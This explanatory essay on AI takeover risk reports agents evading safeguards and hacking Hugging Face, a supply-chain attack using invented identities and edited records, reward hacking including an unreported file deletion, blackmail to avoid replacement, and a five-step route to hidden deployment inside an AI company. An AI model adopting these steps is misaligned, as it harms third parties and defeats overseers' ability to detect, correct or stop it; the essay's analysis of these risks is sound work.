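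Epoch's newest estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), projects how many AI agents future chips could run. It starts from the projected 2025 to 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It then calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory would supply and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can serve. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The estimate assumes that memory continues to limit chip production, the shipments arrive, data centres are ready for the chips, and agents keep needing as much computation as they do now. Agents can also work all 168 hours of the week, so 33 million agents that were never idle would work as many hours as about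 139 million people with 40-hour jobs.

So Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of running copies no longer looks extravagant. It is less certain what those copies could do. The models fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee, and a million workers are useful only if someone can divide the work among them and combine the results. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch, argues that this coordination problem could hold back even millions of automated researchers. The chips needed to run the copies also have owners and customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that demand for agents will outgrow supply, so nobody has a hundred million idle copies.

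If the copies caused trouble, people could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe from shutdown. They might have human allies rent servers for them, or stay on a company's machines while appearing to do its work. He calls this an "AI headquarters", where the systems could earn money, recruit more people and eventually build military equipment.

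A large headquarters is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At 15 agents per chip, a million agents would draw roughly 46 megawatts, nearly 1% of the city's consumption. A utility would notice a customer that size but might take it for an ordinary data centre. A million agents will need less power as models become more efficient, and Epoch finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

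### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated against an outside target for the first time on record. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they evaded its safeguards, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large online library of AI models and datasets.

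OpenAI invited an investigation by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board that OpenAI never approved. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

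The agents formed something like an organisation. One agent started the board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it passed its work to a successor with more computing budget left. The successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often divided them further. Some agents recruited others that were nearly out of budget to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances on the test. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time.

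The agents were also poorly organised, and they duplicated and blocked each other's work. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past it. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating.

The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It discovered only on 20 July that the intruders were its own agents. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents using an unauthorised message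 board as early as May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It concluded that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, work together and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. It traced the behaviour to the agents' habits of cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

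OpenAI had also run the test without protections that it gives its public products. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It found that if its existing system for monitoring the models' written reasoning had been running, the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

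OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, isolated its test environments more strictly and required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The incident added to wider calls for a slowdown. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged their behaviour.

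The attack is good evidence about how AI agents could gain power through computer networks and through their numbers, but it involved no money or machinery. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea. The attack also depended on OpenAI throughout. Activity dropped sharply after 12 July, partly because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs and had no computers of their own on which to continue.

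### From a break-in to control of a company

Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after the investigation that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is not a probability. She was comparing the attack with the cheating that developers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test or look up an answer. Since then, agents had begun to cooperate in large numbers, pursue longer projects and tamper with the records of what they had done. She thought that another jump of the same size could lead to a takeover, which would begin inside an AI company:

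1. Agents set up a hidden deployment, which runs on the company's computers without its knowledge.
2. They compromise the systems that should detect and remove them.
3. The company keeps adding compute and building better models, and the hidden agents draw these models into the group.
4. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls both its operations and the development of later models.
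5. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on the same models, which puts military power within the group's reach.

Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by the end of February 2027. She gave no date for the later steps and said only that it seemed plausible they could all happen.

One reply is that very little happened. No OpenAI customer lost data, and the stolen material was limited. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and he suspected the company of enjoying the attention.

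This attack did little damage, but that is only limited reassurance about the next one. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took a week to notice what they were doing to another company. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to deceive people, and that a later group might not leave such a clear warning.

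The objection that her later steps are conjecture is stronger. No one has seen an AI system draw its successors into a conspiracy or run a company in secret. All five steps would also have to happen. If each had an even chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%, and if each had an 80% chance, about 33%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. People would also have to keep missing the problem for months while giving the same systems more work and more machines.

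Scott Alexander warns against calling a step in such a sequence impossible just because it sounds strange. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he recalls that critics used to say AI would be dangerous only if it could "magically" get billions of dollars of compute. Companies then obtained the compute by ordinary means. The warning is fair, but it gives no reason to think that Cotra's particular steps will follow one another.

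### Machines that build machines

Even if a group of agents controlled an AI company, they would still depend on human labour. People mine the metals, make the chips, keep the power stations running and replace the parts that fail. Butler thought machines would treat people well for this reason. An AI system that fought its human workers before it could replace them would cut off its own supplies. To stay dominant without human cooperation, it would need to control physical production.

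MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to lead to an "industrial explosion," in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In today's economy, people can add machines much faster than workers, so the shortage of workers slows growth. If robots did the work, each new robot would help make more robots, and output would rise faster as their number grew.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides this transformation into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines reproduce themselves with little human help. In the third, factories assemble products atom by atom. The first phase needs no advanced robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI instructions could make each worker about twice as productive, that better management could triple firms' output, and that twice as many people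 might do manual work. Together, these gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold.

Estimates of how fast the economy could grow during the robot phase vary widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on what each US industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He concludes that output could double about once a year, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week, though they also consider how natural resources would limit growth.

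Doubling output every year would be enough to upset the balance of power. A country or company that started with 1% of world output would overtake everyone else combined in seven years if the others didn't grow. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, connects physical output with hard power, since whoever produces the most can also build the most weapons. It also covers why competition makes it difficult for anyone to hold back. This argument doesn't require the AI to be misaligned, because the first to benefit could equally be a government whose machines obey it.

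### How fast the physical world can change

*The Industrial Explosion* gives reasons why factories will lag behind software. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years to improve as much. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training it, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

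Denain and Rivière worked out the number of years, assuming that robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle.

| | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Rate that would be very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | About 20 million |
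| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 1 billion |

Building a factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West. Humanoid robots also need precision gears, and current world output would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. To make 10 million robots a year, manufacturers would need about twenty factories the size of Tesla's largest and 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff them. Governments can speed up industrial expansion, as they have in wartime, but the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War.

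These forecasts assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence might do better. Even so, it would have to start with existing factories and would need human workers for several years. The external limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore strongest in physical industry, but they would not prevent a system from gaining influence through people in the meantime.

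Chips may be the hardest thing for a system to make for itself. Their supply chain runs through so many countries that even China is heavily exposed to a disruption. Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. An AI headquarters cut off from world trade would be in a far worse position. Governments could stop its deliveries of chips or its electricity if they knew where it was and agreed to act. Karnofsky worries that they would hesitate, as they do before attacking a small country that can hit back. If their own hospitals and armies ran on the same models, switching the models off would also seriously harm both.

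Other people's AI systems might help with the defence. After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments. With many companies and governments running capable systems, an attacker would have to overcome those systems as well as human defenders.

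Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AI systems is no protection if they side with each other against humans. The July incident offers some evidence both ways. A few agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

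## Whether such a system would try to take control

An AI system might be able to take control but have no reason to try. Humans inherited a desire for status and territory because it helped their ancestors survive, but computer programs have no such ancestors. The usual argument that machines would seek power anyway is that money, computers and freedom from interference are instrumental goals, meaning they help with almost any project, even one that looks harmless.

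### Instrumental goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro worked this argument out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would play better with more computers and couldn't play at all if it were shut down. Unless its designers took special care, it would therefore resist shutdown, break into other machines and copy itself, even if nobody had programmed it to want to survive. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless something counteracts them.

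In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed five instrumental goals that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The reason for keeping present goals is the least obvious. Suppose a system's goal is to prove theorems, and it learns that its developers plan to retrain it to write advertisements. The retrained system would prove no theorems, so the present system has a reason to prevent the retraining, or to hide whatever made the developers want it. This matters for safety because developers rely on retraining to correct their mistakes.

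Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that dominating people is wrong and refrain, because it could understand the moral reasoning and give it no weight.

Even so, other reasons can outweigh a reason to seek power. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and ordinary obedience at some number *v* in between. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds *v*. A system that wants to run as many computers as possible, forever, might value obedience at 0.01 and would gamble on a 2% chance. A system that wants only to finish this month's accounts gets nearly everything it wants by obeying, so it might value obedience at 0.99 and would need a chance of success above 99%. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems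 with large, long-term goals, and whether AI will have such goals is part of the premise Ngo trusts least.

The same calculation is a reason to be wary of good behaviour. If *v* is 0.5, the system obeys while its chance of taking control is below half and rebels once it is strong enough, so people who had watched only the early years would have seen it cooperate. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

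### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of part of this argument. They modeled the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move an agent between states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They asked which actions would be optimal for most of the possible ways of assigning rewards to states.

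For example, an agent might face two doors. The left door leads to a single room, which the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent can settle in whichever it likes. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, the right door is the correct choice three times in four. With 99 rooms off the corridor, it would be correct 99 times in a hundred.

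The paper measures power, roughly, as the best result an agent can reach from its current position, averaged over the goals it might have. If the value of each room is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that goes left gets 1/2 on average, while one that goes right can choose the best of three rooms, which averages 3/4 (the best of *n* averages *n*/(*n* + 1)). The corridor therefore gives the agent more power, although no room there is better on average than the room on the left.

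The result doesn't depend on random numbers. Any four different values can be assigned to the rooms in 24 possible orders. The highest value is in the left room in 6 of them and in a room off the corridor in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one action leaves open a set of lasting outcomes that matches another action's set and adds more, then most goals, counted this way, favour the first action. Shutdown is like the left room, a single state that never changes. For an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future, most goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

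The dispute is about what this implies for real AI systems. Developers choose the training data, reward some kinds of behaviour and discard models that turn out badly, so a system's goals aren't drawn at random. If training made the left room the best one for nine agents in ten, only one in ten would have a reason to take the right door, however many rooms the corridor had.

Turner himself later objected to people citing the theorems as evidence about trained systems. The theorems cover agents that maximise a reward perfectly, and training doesn't produce such agents. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that training need not even produce systems that care about reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, but the finished system may value something else.

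In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list with decision theory. Even when he assumed an agent's desires were random, he found only three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to preserve present desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other goals on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

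David Thorstad, another philosopher, raises several difficulties with these theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). A central one is that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. Someone who saves money instead of spending it keeps more options open without ruling anyone. To conclude from the theorems that a machine would take over, one must also assume that it would keep its options open by taking options away from people.

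Defenders can answer both objections, but only by adding claims about the world. The argument still works for goals that aren't random if resources help with most of the goals that training actually produces. AI companies train agents to complete long, difficult tasks, and extra time, computing power and access help most with those. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also extended the theorems to agents that are far from optimal, as long as small changes could redirect them towards many different targets. If a machine's plans were large enough, gaining power would eventually come at people's expense, because humans own the computers and can switch them off, and their decisions would limit its options.

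These answers are reasonable, but they have not been proved mathematically. The mathematics establishes that a system can prefer to keep its options open without having a human psychology, but it does not give the probability that a particular trained system will seek power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument for it into six premises and estimated how likely each was if all the previous ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

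| Premise | Probability, given the previous ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, make plans and understand what power over humans would bring | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek unintended power than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
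| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5%. The 5.4% in the row above answers the narrower question of whether humans would lose control.

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises brings it to 12%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

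The first two premises look much closer to settled than they did in 2021, given what AI agents can already do and how much companies spend on them. Treating them as certain and keeping his other four numbers gives a total of about 10%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what would motivate such a system and whether people could stop one that went wrong.

Later estimates by others have not narrowed the range much. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He told the *Financial Times* that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20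 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. There are no past cases from which to calculate any of these estimates.

### Wrong goals or no ambition

MIRI, which has worked on this problem for longer than almost anyone, is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, partly because it thinks a superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals.

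Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its goals line by line. Many different goals can lead to the same good scores. An agent trained to handle a company's complaints, for example, might have learned to aim at satisfied customers, high ratings, or an empty complaints queue. During training, all three goals lead to much the same behaviour. If the agent later gained control of the complaints system, the easiest way to achieve the last goal would be to make it impossible to complain.

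MIRI also considers it very likely that superintelligence will be goal-oriented. This is more plausible for the agents companies now sell than it was for the chatbots of a few years ago, since customers pay for agents that get around obstacles and finish the job. MIRI's confidence that training will fail to give AI the intended goals is the weaker part of its case. Training has made AI models fairly good at doing what users mean, and MIRI's argument depends on training failing in a way that gets worse as systems become more powerful. That could happen if a system met situations unlike anything in its training, as a system with new powers certainly would. But the argument also depends on a prediction about future training methods, and developers can learn from failures that come early enough.

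Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks people who worry about an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have this drive because they evolved as social animals. AI never had to compete for mates or food, so in their view it would not want to dominate unless somebody gave it that drive.

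This is a good argument against expecting machines to seek power for its own sake, but Russell's argument about the off switch doesn't assume that they would. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, LeCun replied that designers would notice a machine resisting shutdown and add objectives to prevent the resistance. That leaves an engineering disagreement about whether the added objectives would still work in a system cleverer than its designers, and whether designers would see the failures while they were still small.

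Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides differed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts or values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, with each person's own AI assistant blocking manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks unwanted mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

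Disagreements of this kind should respond to evidence, and AI agents have begun to supply some.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven AI models could hack. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

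In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted the code to a public open-source project, researched the project's volunteer maintainers, and used several invented identities to pressure one of them into approving it. When someone questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

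The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, though some of the activity had begun three days earlier.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, but the instructions didn't forbid it either, because AISI hadn't thought that necessary. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

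An agent with a narrow goal acquired accounts, sought allies and hid its conduct from people who could stop it, because doing so helped it pursue that goal. This looks like a small version of what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. It is evidence that harmful instrumental behaviour can appear without anyone programming a drive for it.

But this behaviour is poor evidence that the agents wanted control. An agent can break rules to get past an obstacle in its task without wanting power over the people who set the rules. No agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems, as a system bent on its own survival might well have done. The worry is that a system with the same disposition, given a larger task, might try to get around a government's decision to switch something off.

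### Whether Mythos 5 knew

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident would be closer to a mistake than to misconduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their records with a summary, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation without internet access. With 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

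The investigators also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it kept attacking. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. Knowing the right answer was evidently not enough to control their behavior, which gives some support to MIRI's worry that training can work in one setting and fail in another.

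Mythos 5 also reasoned badly. It inferred, for example, that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. The investigators identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task, though they acknowledge that this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes this incident and three of the company's own to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

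To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could attack an uninvolved third party. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the stated reason when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
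| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The models in the last two rows got the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly got stuck. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might therefore do much worse, and OpenAI's models in this test did attack more often from one generation to the next.

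Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but it is hard to tell whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. They were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been less willing to attack if it had thought the targets were real. All of these figures come from hacking challenges, and the investigators don't claim that they carry over to other work.

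Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Scientific American mentions a similar incident in which a Meta model got internet access through a testing error and exploited a weakness at another company. The incidents had different causes, but Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that they shared a lack of monitoring.

### How often models cheat

Hacking tests invite bad behaviour, but Gray Swan, an AI security company, has measured how often agents cheat on more ordinary jobs. It published the results in early December 2026. The company looked at reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut without properly doing what its user wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

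*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

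Rates vary almost as widely within a single company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, against 62.8% for the older Flash model. A capable model therefore does not inevitably cheat at a high rate, and LeCun can fairly cite these figures as a sign that engineers can reduce cheating. But if companies ran a million agents a day on comparable tasks, even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating a day, though most would be trivial.

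An agent that deletes someone's file to meet a target has shown that it will put the target ahead of what its user wanted, but this is little evidence of whether it has any plans beyond the end of the task. A cheating rate therefore doesn't measure the probability of takeover. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reflects a more worried reading. That reading has some support. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

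Agents are also much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, when they had no examples from teammates to follow. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a fresh problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Tests of one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often agents in a large group would cheat.

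An experiment that threatens an AI system with replacement bears more directly on whether it would try to take control. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, gave each of 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real office. But the model resisted replacement even though nobody had asked it to protect itself. When it was asked to consider whether the situation was a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was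 not.

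## How human control could fade without a takeover

Human control could fade even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Butler imagined something like this in 1863, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might happen in a modern society. Kulveit and colleagues observe that markets, governments and culture mostly serve people, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

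### Work and culture

About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they are paid to, and their customers can pay mainly because they work too. If AI did the work instead, the money would go to the AI's owners, and production would shift toward what they wanted.

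Human control could fade even if no company wanted it to. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and AI workers need no sleep, minimum wage or years of training. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes machines more likely to take over those jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams were cheaper but their work reflected human values less well, human control could start to fade while most people still had jobs.

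Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people spend fell from 70% to 14%, people would spend twice as much as before but direct a much smaller part of the economy. This relative disempowerment could feel like prosperity. It becomes absolute if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

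Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, particularly praises the point that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most ideas, an idea could thrive without benefiting its human followers.

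Sydney, a moody and manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023, is a small example of how human control could fade. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it has survived partly because models reproduce it easily.

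### A state that no longer needs wages

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Some simple figures illustrate what could happen when that need disappears.

A hypothetical government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from companies. If a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose $8 billion, or 8% of its revenue, so it has good reason to listen to workers. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects $300 billion, $285 billion from AI companies and $15 billion from workers. The same strike would now reduce its revenue by 0.5%, while AI companies could reduce it by 9.5% by moving a tenth of their business abroad.

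Elections still take place, but the government risks less by ignoring voters between them, and educating people no longer pays for itself. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but that check also disappears if machines do their job.

The government could share its new revenue as a basic income. This would keep people fed, but they would rely for their living on a state that hardly needed them. Kulveit and colleagues use this case to explain why one institution may fail to correct another. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The resulting laws and attitudes would let them replace still more people.

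The closest real cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the public much. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI output, makes the same comparison, but it states that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe of two high-income countries. The Gulf states instead suggest that a government can keep its citizens comfortable without giving them much say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay tax on their wages, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people's labour.

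### Selection among AI systems

Competition also affects which AI systems become common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution can happen outside biology, wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and have some traits that help them spread. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build different designs, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

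Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, and less responsible ones telling theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. If such agents began with 1% of the market and their business grew 10% a month relative to that of the law-abiding agents, they would have half the market in about four years.

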